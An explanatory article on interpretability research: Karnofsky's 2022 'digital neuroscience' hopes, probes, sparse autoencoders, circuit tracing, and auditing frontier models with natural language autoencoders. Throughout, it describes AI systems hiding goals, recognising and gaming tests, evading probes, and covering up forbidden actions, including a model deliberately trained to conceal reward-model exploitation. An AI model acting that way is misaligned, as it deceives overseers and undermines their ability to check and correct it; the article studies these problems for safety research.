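# Digital neuroscience: reading and changing AI internal states to check alignment

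## What Karnofsky hoped for in 2022, and why

Digital neuroscience is an informal name for examining the numbers inside an AI system to read, and perhaps rewrite, its aims. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the term in 2022 for one of his main reasons to hope that advanced AI might turn out safe. Researchers usually call the field interpretability. One branch, mechanistic interpretability, explains a network's behaviour by studying its internal computations. Karnofsky's hope concerns AI alignment, the effort to build AI systems that pursue the aims their developers intend.

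Digital neuroscience exists because developers do not write down a modern AI system's aims. They give an artificial neural network a task, score the result, and adjust the strengths of its many connections so that better results become more likely. After enough rounds the network does the task well, but the developers can't tell why by reading the connection strengths. In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a December 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky pointed out that nobody can search the code of the chess program AlphaZero and find an idea like "try not to lose my queen". He used "aim" to mean only that a system makes calculations and plans toward a state of the world, as a chess program does toward checkmate.

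The essay, written for general readers, presented digital neuroscience alongside two other hopes: limiting what AI systems know or plan for, and having AI systems check one another. Four months earlier, Karnofsky had discussed many of the same ideas for specialists in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022). "Transformative AI" roughly means AI that can automate scientific and technological research and so speed it up dramatically.

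### Why behaviour is not enough

Karnofsky started from the problem that a safe AI system and a dangerous one that hides the danger well can look the same in every test of behaviour. He borrowed an analogy from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. The child has no résumés or references to go on, only whatever interview or work trial they can invent. Some applicants sincerely want to help, some want to please the child in the short run, and some want the money and power for themselves. Honest candidates and competent schemers will both do well in any trial the child can design.

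In the Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky split the difficulty into four problems. The "Lance Armstrong problem" is named after the cyclist who looked unusually clean during a crackdown on doping because he hid his own doping unusually well. Better testing doesn't straightforwardly help, since it also rewards better concealment. In the "King Lear problem", Lear had to judge how his daughters would treat him after he gave up the throne, using only evidence from when he still held it. An AI system might likewise behave well while humans are in control and differently once they are not, and nobody can cleanly test the second situation in advance. The third problem is that today's systems may be too weak to show the behaviour researchers need to study, much as mice are poor stand-ins for people in medical research. The fourth is that later systems may so far exceed human ability that earlier lessons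 stop applying.

Ordinary training can make the Armstrong problem worse. If developers penalise bad behaviour whenever they notice it, and trust the system once they stop noticing any, the training equally favours systems that don't misbehave and systems that misbehave only when they won't be caught. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, recounts a later, mild example. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% misaligned on the company's misalignment tests, but it had recognised them as tests. The score was therefore weak evidence that the model's aims were good, though this doesn't show that they were bad.

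Hence the appeal of looking inside. In Karnofsky's version of the analogy, the eight-year-old might turn out to be a mind-reader.

### What there is to read

A language model processes text in a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for each piece of text. This list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per number, often thousands in all. Much of interpretability relies on the finding that some directions in this space correspond to concepts people recognise. Researchers call these directions features.

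Three dimensions are enough to show how reading and writing work. Suppose the activation is h = (2, 1, 0), and suppose researchers have found that the direction v = (0.6, 0.8, 0) stands for some concept, say "this statement is false". To read how strongly the concept is present, they take the dot product, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up:

h · v = (2 × 0.6) + (1 × 0.8) + (0 × 0) = 2.0

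A simple classifier built on a score like this is called a probe. Researchers usually find v by collecting activations from texts that people have sorted into two groups, such as true and false statements, and looking for the direction that best separates the groups.

Writing uses the same direction. Subtracting 2.0 times v from h removes the concept:

(2, 1, 0) − 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (0.8, −0.6, 0)

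The new activation scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 on the probe. Adding v instead would have raised the score. Steering means making either change while the model runs, so that all its later computations start from the altered activation.

The score of 2.0 measures how far h points along v. It doesn't show whether v stands for falsehood or for something that happened to go along with falsehood in the sorted examples. An edit can also change concepts that nobody meant to touch. For example, a second concept has the direction w = (0.8, 0.6, 0), which lies close to v. The edit lowers h's score on that concept from 2.2 to 0.28.

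In 2022 researchers could decode only parts of large networks, or the whole of very small and deliberately simplified ones. Karnofsky's hopes were about what this research might lead to.

### Four uses for an AI company

In the August post, Karnofsky wrote what he called a nearcast, which considers what people should do if the key events arrive very soon, in a world much like the present one. He imagines an AI company, Magma, that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year by training a model on human feedback across many kinds of task. Magma has six months to two years to take special precautions before a competitor is likely to deploy something similar. It may cause a catastrophe by deploying a misaligned system, but if it holds back, someone less careful may cause one.

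Karnofsky listed four things Magma could do with the ability to decode a model's internal states.

The simplest use was to test for deceptive or manipulative intent, as a check on whether Magma's other safety work was succeeding. Magma could also train on internal states, rewarding the model for activations that look honest as well as for answers that look good. More ambitiously, it might reverse-engineer a whole model into readable code, see what the model is doing and why, and edit the code to change its goals in predictable ways. It could also let AI systems inspect one another, and reward some of them for exposing problems in others and explaining what they found.

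He argued for this last use on the grounds that an AI examiner doesn't need to be cleverer than people in general to catch another AI system in a lie. It needs to share the other system's unusual abilities, so that it can notice openings for deception that humans miss. He also discussed two weaknesses at length. A human still has to decide which of two disagreeing AI systems to believe, and the systems might collude.

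Karnofsky considered these tools a major part of the plan. He thought a big enough success at decoding could make up for many other failures, and that a total lack of progress would weaken nearly every other measure Magma might take. He expected a result somewhere between the two.

### Why testing looked better than training

Karnofsky thought that decoding internal states might prove "of limited use for training, but much more use for testing". The toy example can show why he thought so, and his reasoning matters for the work that followed.

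Say Magma penalises the model whenever its activations score high on v, the falsehood direction. Training will then push the score down, either because the model stops producing falsehoods or because the information moves somewhere the probe doesn't measure. The activation (0.8, −0.6, 2) also scores 0 on v, because v's third entry is 0, yet it could carry all the old content along the third axis. The penalty doesn't favour either outcome, since both lower the score. In the second case, Magma will have trained the model to pass its lie detector while still producing falsehoods.

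A tool that Magma uses only for testing creates no such pressure. If training has never penalised a model for its internal structure, there is no particular reason why its internals would conceal problems, and Karnofsky expected decoding to reveal whatever problems exist, except in a system capable enough to anticipate the test and arrange its internals to pass.

This only works if the company responds properly to a failed audit. Karnofsky wrote that Magma should conclude that its methods aren't working, look for fundamental improvements, and warn others, rather than penalise the behaviour and move on. As the December essay explains more plainly, a company that shuts down every system that looks unsafe on the inside may end up selecting for systems that only look safe. Testing is therefore less separate from training than it first appears. Discarding nine models and deploying the tenth because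 it passed is also a form of selection, though a much weaker one than millions of small adjustments during training.

Karnofsky did not rule out training on internal states. In a footnote to the August post, he suggested that the danger might be manageable because researchers might be able to show that fairly basic methods of such training improve a model's behaviour and "motives" as judged by more sophisticated methods that were not used in the training. This check is more reassuring the more the two sets of methods differ. If both rely on v, a model that evades one also evades the other.

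Karnofsky also suggested that imperfect checks could help a lot, because even a small rise in the odds of catching deception "could lower the returns to it greatly". Two forecasters who replied to the post at length doubted this. Suppose supervisors believe they catch some kind of deception half the time, and double the penalty to compensate. If they really catch it one time in twenty, the expected penalty is a tenth of what they intended. They could raise the penalty further, but supervisors sometimes punish honest work by mistake, and if those mistaken penalties become large enough, the system may stop doing anything useful. Deterrence therefore needs a low rate of false alarms as well as some chance of detection. The objection seems right, and it applies to probes as much as to human supervisors. Researchers need examples of serious deception to measure a probe's error rates on it, and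 because of the mouse problem they may not have any until late.

### The search for a sign that cannot be faked

Karnofsky counted much of the work on Eliciting Latent Knowledge as digital neuroscience. This research agenda, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), asks how to get an AI system to report what it "knows". Suppose people train a model to answer questions and mark each answer right or wrong. The model can score well either by reporting its own picture of the world or by predicting what a human judge would believe. These two strategies give different answers only where the judge is mistaken, and the marks are no help in those cases. The agenda therefore looks for patterns inside the network that go with honesty and that a dishonest system couldn't reproduce. One proposal Karnofsky mentions is to penalise computation time, on the assumption that working out what a human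 would believe takes more steps than simply reporting.

### Four outcomes and a forecast

In December Karnofsky described a range of ways the research might turn out.

- Failure: networks grow larger and harder to make sense of, and studying them stays about as hard as studying human brains. Nobody has anything like lie detection for AI.
- Basic mind-reading: researchers can get a handle on whether a system is behaving deceptively, for instance because it represents the world in a way that contradicts its statements, and on whether it is aiming at some strange goal that nobody intended.
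- Advanced mind-reading: researchers understand the system's "thought process" in detail, including how any unintended aims arose, and can keep making small adjustments until they can verify that none remain.
- Mind-writing, or digital neurosurgery: researchers alter the network directly instead of relying on trial-and-error training.

Basic mind-reading gives developers early warnings, or early evidence that things are fine, so they can adjust how cautious they are. Karnofsky warned that it might not provide a fix. Advanced mind-reading is a big step beyond this because it has to support the claim that the system has no unintended aims at all, and finding only the things developers knew to look for isn't enough to support that claim.

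Mind-writing only partly belongs at the top of the scale. The subtraction worked through above already directly alters a network's internal state, and it needs only one direction and very little understanding. The hard part is knowing what else the edit will change, which requires something closer to advanced mind-reading.

Karnofsky expected the field to achieve at least basic mind-reading if transformative AI was several decades away. If it was less than a decade away, he put the chance at "around 50/50". He thought the more ambitious outcomes were less likely, though "definitely possible", and gave no numbers for them. The forecast is hard to score strictly, because his phrase "get a handle on" could cover anything from a probe that beats guessing to a dependable detector. Still, it was a fairly sober estimate from someone presenting the idea as a reason for hope.

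His most specific worry was that AI systems might learn to manipulate their own "digital brains". Mind-reading would then face the Lance Armstrong problem too, because a system could make its activations look clean, just as it could its behaviour. He thought this should be quite a bit harder for a system than ordinary deception, at least until its abilities went far beyond human ones. He also worried that very advanced systems might reason with concepts people can't grasp, such as an imaginary one he called "glooble". No one could build a probe for glooble in the usual way, because no one could sort the examples into those that involve it and those that don't.

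### His ties to the field, and what he has said since

Karnofsky disclosed his personal connections to this work in the Cold Takes essay. His wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic and is its president, and some of the best-known mechanistic interpretability researchers work there. He also sat on the board of ARC. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in Fortune that he joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025. His Harvard profile, Berkman Klein Center's *Holden Karnofsky*, describes his job as designing the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its public framework for managing the risks of more capable models. He led the development of the policy's third version, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. His later views on AI safety are therefore those of an employee with a large family stake in one of the companies concerned.

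Karnofsky has not since become more optimistic about reading AI minds. In a July 2023 interview, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he still described developers as building AI systems without "much insight into whether they have goals". Two years later, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he was much more positive about alignment research in general, though he had once expected little from it. Researchers could now deliberately train models to misbehave and see which remedies worked.

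Karnofsky made two remarks in that interview that suggest different conclusions about internal evidence. The host read out a passage from a private document Karnofsky wrote around the start of 2025, in which he imagines himself as an AI system plotting to take over while three other AI systems watch him and someone probes his brain with even moderate success. He thinks he would feel his cause was pretty hopeless. In this scenario a mediocre probe is valuable because it is one of several obstacles that a plotter has to get past, and the plotter has to get past all of them.

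Elsewhere in the conversation he considered an AI system that behaves helpfully and honestly for years, is given more and more responsibility, and acts against people only once it can't lose. He said developers might have "some interpretability signs" that it was thinking about deception, but probably nothing really convincing if it had never behaved badly. This is the King Lear problem again, the case for which he had originally wanted a mind-reader. A probe can make plotting harder for an AI without being accurate enough to show that a system with a clean record is plotting.

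## Taking models apart into features and circuits, 2023 to 2026

A probe measures one concept that researchers chose in advance. Karnofsky's advanced mind-reading needs something closer to a full inventory of the concepts a model uses, and an account of how they combine to produce its behaviour. The obvious starting point is the neuron, a single entry in one of the lists of numbers that a layer computes. If each neuron stood for one concept, researchers could build the inventory by labelling neurons one at a time.

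Early results were discouraging. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic described a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call a neuron that responds to unrelated inputs polysemantic.

### More concepts than dimensions

The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but three features can share them if they spread out evenly:

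a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87)

When only a is active, at strength 1, the activation is (1, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative ones to zero, as many networks do inside each layer, leaves 1, 0 and 0, which are the exact strengths of the three features.

When a and b are both active at strength 1, the activation is their sum, (0.5, 0.87). Each then reads as only 0.5, because their directions point partly against each other. If all three are active at strength 1, they cancel out and the activation is (0, 0).

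The scheme therefore works only if features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. Many concepts are plausibly sparse, since most text involves neither Hebrew nor DNA. Large networks also have far more dimensions than this example, so they can fit many extra directions with much less overlap.

If superposition is right, a network can contain clear concepts and still have neurons that are hard to interpret. The first number in the toy activation is part of all three features, so anyone who studied it on its own would find it polysemantic.

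### Building a dictionary

Bricken and colleagues tried to recover the hidden features with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few entries from a large dictionary. It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation x into a list of feature strengths f, and the decoder adds up the matching directions d to produce a copy of x:

f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

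copy = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

W is a table of numbers that scores the activation against every dictionary entry, b and c are constants learned in training, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. Training adjusts all of these, and the directions, to make the following loss small:

loss = (squared distance between x and its copy) + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term rewards accurate copying. The second is a sparsity penalty, whose weight λ the researchers choose. Without it, the dictionary could describe the same activation in many ways. In the toy example, (1, 0) is 1 × a, but it is also 1.5a + 0.5b + 0.5c, since equal amounts of the three directions cancel. Both descriptions copy the activation perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 2.5λ for the second, so training favors the one with a single active feature.

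The penalty also makes the autoencoder underestimate feature strengths. When only feature a is active, with a true strength of 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, where f is the strength the autoencoder assigns. The loss is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2, so if λ is 0.2, the assigned strength is 0.9 instead of 1.

Unlike a probe, this method needs no sorted examples. Researchers train the dictionary first, then work out what each entry means by looking at the text that activates it and what changes when they turn it up or down. The method could therefore, in principle, find a concept nobody had thought to look for.

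Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a model with one layer of 512 neurons. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 closely. Separate features stood for such things as DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. A person rated features and neurons for interpretability on a scale up to 14, without knowing which was which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it, and the median feature scored 12.

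*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest dictionary had about 34 million features, all for a single layer in the middle of the model. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to a milder version, "Golden Gate Claude", for a day, and it steered nearly every conversation back to the bridge.

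This was an example of Karnofsky's mind-writing, and good evidence that the feature affected behaviour. The dictionary also had features related to deception and seeking power. Those are harder to interpret, because a model needs some representation of lying to understand a novel about a liar, even if it never lies.

The dictionary also left a lot out. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, described a more general loss in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024). Replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's copies usually reduced a language model's performance to about that of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This is a serious gap for anyone trying to verify a model's motives, because nobody knows what the missing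 part contains.

### From features to circuits

A dictionary gives researchers a list of parts without showing how they interact. In March 2025 Anthropic published a method called attribution graphs for tracing these interactions. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues explained it in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

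The researchers first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It uses a few active features to predict how a layer's neurons will affect later layers, rather than to copy an activation. They used it to build a replacement model with about 30 million features in place of the neurons. For each prompt, they added a correction for whatever the features failed to predict, so that the replacement's output exactly matched the original's. They also froze the attention pattern, which determines how much each word draws on the words before it.

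With those pieces fixed, one feature's influence on a later one is the first feature's strength multiplied by a constant, and the influences on any feature add up. The researchers drew a graph with an arrow for each influence, deleted the weak arrows, and grouped similar features by hand. They then suppressed or boosted a group in the original model and checked whether the output changed as they expected from the graph.

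Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to activate features for saying "Austin". A weaker path ran directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This showed that the model had at least partly worked out the state as an intermediate step, and hadn't just memorised that Dallas goes with Austin.

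The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even then, they captured only some of what the model was doing, and because the method froze the attention pattern, they couldn't show why the model attended to one word over another. Understanding a single graph, for a prompt of a few dozen words, could take hours. Advanced mind-reading would have to work on long tasks and on the prompts where a dangerous aim matters most, and nobody had reason to think those would fall in the successful quarter.

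### Two laboratories change course

A dictionary can look meaningful without being useful. Bricken and colleagues had looked for a single measure of how well an autoencoder was working, but hadn't found a satisfactory one. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested autoencoders on a practical task, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the results in March 2025 in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*.

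The researchers trained simple probes on a model's raw activations to detect harmful user requests, and compared them with probes that could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder. They tested both types of probe on familiar kinds of request and on kinds of jailbreak (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) that were absent from the training data. If autoencoder features are the concepts a model really uses, the probes limited to those features should do better on unfamiliar prompts, because they have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

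The opposite happened. The ordinary probes were nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using the single best feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A probe using about 20 features did well on familiar requests but clearly worse on the jailbreaks. Ordinary probes also got worse when the researchers trained them on the autoencoder's copies of activations, which suggests that the copies had lost useful information. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed about half the gap.

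The comparison favours probes in one respect, because the researchers already knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. An autoencoder's main advantage is that it might find something unexpected, which this test couldn't show. Still, harmful intent is a fairly simple concept, and a complete inventory of a model's concepts should have included it. The team made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

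In December 2025 the same team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), moving from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to specific problems that bear on whether advanced AI goes well. They were disappointed with how much the ambitious approach had achieved, in their own work and in other people's. Most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now mattered, such as long chains of reasoning and agents acting in complicated environments. Models had also become capable enough for researchers to study worrying behaviour directly, which eases Karnofsky's mouse problem. And because interpretability researchers can easily fool themselves, the team wanted to measure progress on concrete tasks and try simple methods before complicated ones.

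Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team had mainly tried to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into components. It now put more weight on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying models at other levels of detail.

Lindsey's reasons had more to do with urgency. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Newer models could do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so checks based on what they wrote might miss more. Alignment training also often generalised poorly, and the team wanted to be able to predict its effects.

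Anthropic still works on the older tools, and its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a project on a new kind of sparse autoencoder. But by the end of 2026, two of the teams best placed to attempt advanced mind-reading had turned most of their attention to narrower questions, without either having shown that a full account of a model is impossible.

### Were the networks tangled in the first place?

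Nick Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, thinks the field gave up on neurons too early. While at OpenAI, he helped find some of the original evidence for superposition. In October 2026, he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread that evidence. If he is right, they can study a network's own neurons and don't need a second model that loses information.

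His strongest evidence comes from InceptionV1, an older image-recognition network in which one neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He had once found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. He then retrained the network with newer architectural features, keeping its size and training data the same, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also interpretable. The smaller ones had a general car neuron where the larger ones had neurons for many kinds of car. Superposition would predict that the smaller versions pack unrelated concepts together to save space, but he did not find this.

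Cammarata's preliminary audits of language models covered Qwen3-32B, an open model. He counted the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately and called them poles. He estimated that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He thinks many apparently unrelated jobs come from a neuron extending its original job step by step. One neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He warned that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation has to be before it is ignored.

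A calculation in the 2023 Anthropic paper supports part of Cammarata's argument, that a neuron can be polysemantic without any superposition. Suppose a model has one on-off neuron and must handle four equally common inputs, A, B, C and D, each followed by its own word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the second arrangement. But the calculation also gives a reason to expect some mixed neurons even in a healthy network.

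Cammarata and his Goodfire colleagues followed the essay with a more technical paper in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each piece of text to a few of its many specialised subnetworks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of activations in those subnetworks raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote short descriptions of neurons, and a second model used the descriptions to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether a neuron would fire on a passage. This test was fairly easy, however, because the comparison passages were random text. The paper also acknowledges that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

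Independent work gives the neuron view some support. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires in two unrelated contexts, the author of the fourth Gospel and the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, but it promotes the word "John" in both. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they found that neurons could steer models about as well as trained methods. For detecting harmful text, neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, much as autoencoder features had in DeepMind's tests.

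Both sides may be partly right, since they sometimes mean different places in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream (the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to) but not among the neurons inside the layers. She argues that compression is much more necessary in the stream, and that superposition everywhere would create too much interference.

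A harder problem for Goodfire is the number of neurons involved. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token (a word or piece of a word) rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if every neuron has a clear label, nobody can follow 286,000 of them interacting to produce one token without a good way to summarise what they do together.

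Prominent researchers were also unconvinced, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimated that people understand under 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

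Combinations of parts matter a great deal for alignment, since a hidden aim would presumably show up in the way many parts work together over a long task. Some work on combinations is encouraging. As inneratom-ai acknowledges, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit lab, showed in November 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be sparse and faithful to the original model.

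## Reading and changing the thoughts of frontier models, 2025 and 2026

From 2025, researchers increasingly asked narrow questions about frontier models, the most capable ones available, such as whether a model had a hidden goal or had recognised something it wasn't mentioning. They could ask these questions without fully understanding how a model worked. The answers were hard to check because nobody knows the true goals of a commercial model. One way around this problem was to plant a goal in a model and see whether other people could find it.

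### A planted goal

In March 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues described a test of this kind, called an auditing game, in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to seek high scores from reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) later reused this model and described how it got this goal in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first stage of training included made-up documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all reward models. For example, the documents claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that tell people to see a doctor. In the second stage the model learned to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that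 it was doing so.

To win, an auditor has to find the one reason behind the model's dozens of odd habits, which is that the model predicts that reward models will rate them highly. An auditor who notices that it puts chocolate in every recipe has found only one of the habits.

Marks and colleagues tested both auditors who could only converse with the model and auditors who could look inside it. Interpretability tools helped auditors win, but success depended on access to the training data. Auditors used the tools to trace an odd habit of the model to the documents that explained it. When AI agents later played the game, they succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pointed out, the autoencoder may have been little more than a search tool for incriminating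 text. A company that audits a real model may have no such text to find.

### Turning activations into sentences

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tried the game again with a natural language autoencoder, or NLA. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA compresses an activation and then rebuilds it, but the compressed version is a few paragraphs of English. It uses three copies of one language model:

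- The target is the model under study. The researchers freeze it and only collect its activations.
- The verbalizer receives one activation, in the place where a word would normally go in its prompt, and writes a description of it.
- The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation.

At first the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore warm-start both trainable copies. They ask Claude Opus 4.5 to guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each of many text snippets. The verbalizer learns to produce these guesses from the target's activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the guesses.

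Reinforcement learning then takes over, and the guesses are no longer needed. For each activation the verbalizer writes several descriptions. The reconstructor turns each one back into an activation, and training makes the descriptions that gave the closest match more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile learns from its own errors. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

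fraction explained = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean, and their reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the fraction of variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Always guessing the mean would score 0. The warm start scored 0.3 to 0.4, and training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

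This score doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the verbalizer and reconstructor could have developed a private code. Some early runs without the warm start degenerated into garbled text while their scores rose, which a separate penalty now discourages. To check for such a code, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the useful information seems to be in the words' ordinary meaning.

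Researchers can use an NLA to find ideas they hadn't thought to test. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and before the question gave any real reason to think of it. The model seemed to have concluded that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers suspected faulty training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

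The NLA gave a modest advantage in the auditing game. The researchers trained it only on generic text and gave it to an AI auditor that had no access to the training data. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the auditor found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other tools. In a typical successful attempt, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions, and found some that linked the habit to known biases in reward models.

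At least 85% of audits still failed to find the goal. The researchers also trained the NLA on a layer near the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't have that information. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models, which are what the auditor has to find.

### Does the model know it is being tested?

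The researchers also used NLAs on Claude Opus 4.6 to look for evaluation awareness, a model's internal recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test may write "this looks like a test" in its reasoning, or it may not mention it. In one scenario, Claude learns that the engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail him and never mentioned a test, yet one NLA description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

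Anthropic found signs of evaluation awareness on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and in under 1% of real conversations. On a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while coding, the figure was 16%, even though Claude never mentioned being tested.

These percentages depend heavily on the method. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 points from each response and counted the whole response as aware if the description of any point referred to a test. If each description had a 0.6% chance of doing so, independently of the others, 50 samples would flag 26% of responses, since 1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 0.26. Ten samples would flag 6%, and 200 would flag 70%. The method can also miss awareness that a response states explicitly. In the blackmail scenario, it flagged fewer responses than a simple search for written statements did, because the statements took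 up only a small part of a long response.

The comparison between tests and real use is more informative, because the method was the same for both. The researchers also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, and the measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven. Steering the model towards or away from the idea of a test moved the measurement in the expected direction. These results are decent evidence that the NLA picks up something real about evaluation awareness, though they don't show how strongly the model suspects a test on any one occasion.

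### Fluent descriptions can be false

NLAs also produce made-up claims. When Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a rabbit, its NLA produced a quote about wearing a white jacket that was not in the text. In Anthropic's own tests on Opus 4.6, 64% of the NLA's claims about the theme of a text were right, compared with 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details.

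Researchers tested the problem more directly in 2026 on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. They changed the guesses that Claude supplies for the warm start and observed how reinforcement learning affected them. When every guess ended with a demand to destroy Carthage, the verbalizer stopped producing that sentence within the first 12% of training. This is reassuring because the sentence was irrelevant and only took up space.

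They then asked Claude to make the guesses false. The resulting NLA explained 0.68 of the variance, almost as much as the 0.70 of a normally trained one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. A claim counts as plausible here if it is true of the text the model was reading, since nobody has a list of the model's real thoughts. Even the normal NLA made few plausible claims, and reinforcement learning reduced their share from 21% after the warm start to 7.6% at the end. The model was small, and the researchers used a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's recipe. But Anthropic's Opus 4.6 NLA was far more accurate with a lower reconstruction score, 0.61, so a good score doesn't guarantee good descriptions.

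One reason false text can rebuild an activation is that Claude usually quoted the last word of the snippet correctly even when told to lie, and that word matters a great deal to the reconstruction. False claims can also carry information if they are consistently wrong in the same way. If the verbalizer always writes "fourteenth-century Portugal" for texts about Latin American textiles, the reconstructor can learn what the phrase stands for. More generally, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction tests whether a description is enough to identify an activation, and a wrong description can be enough. In a test by Slava Chalnev, who independently invented a similar method, descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple probes were better at classifying the same activations, according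 to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

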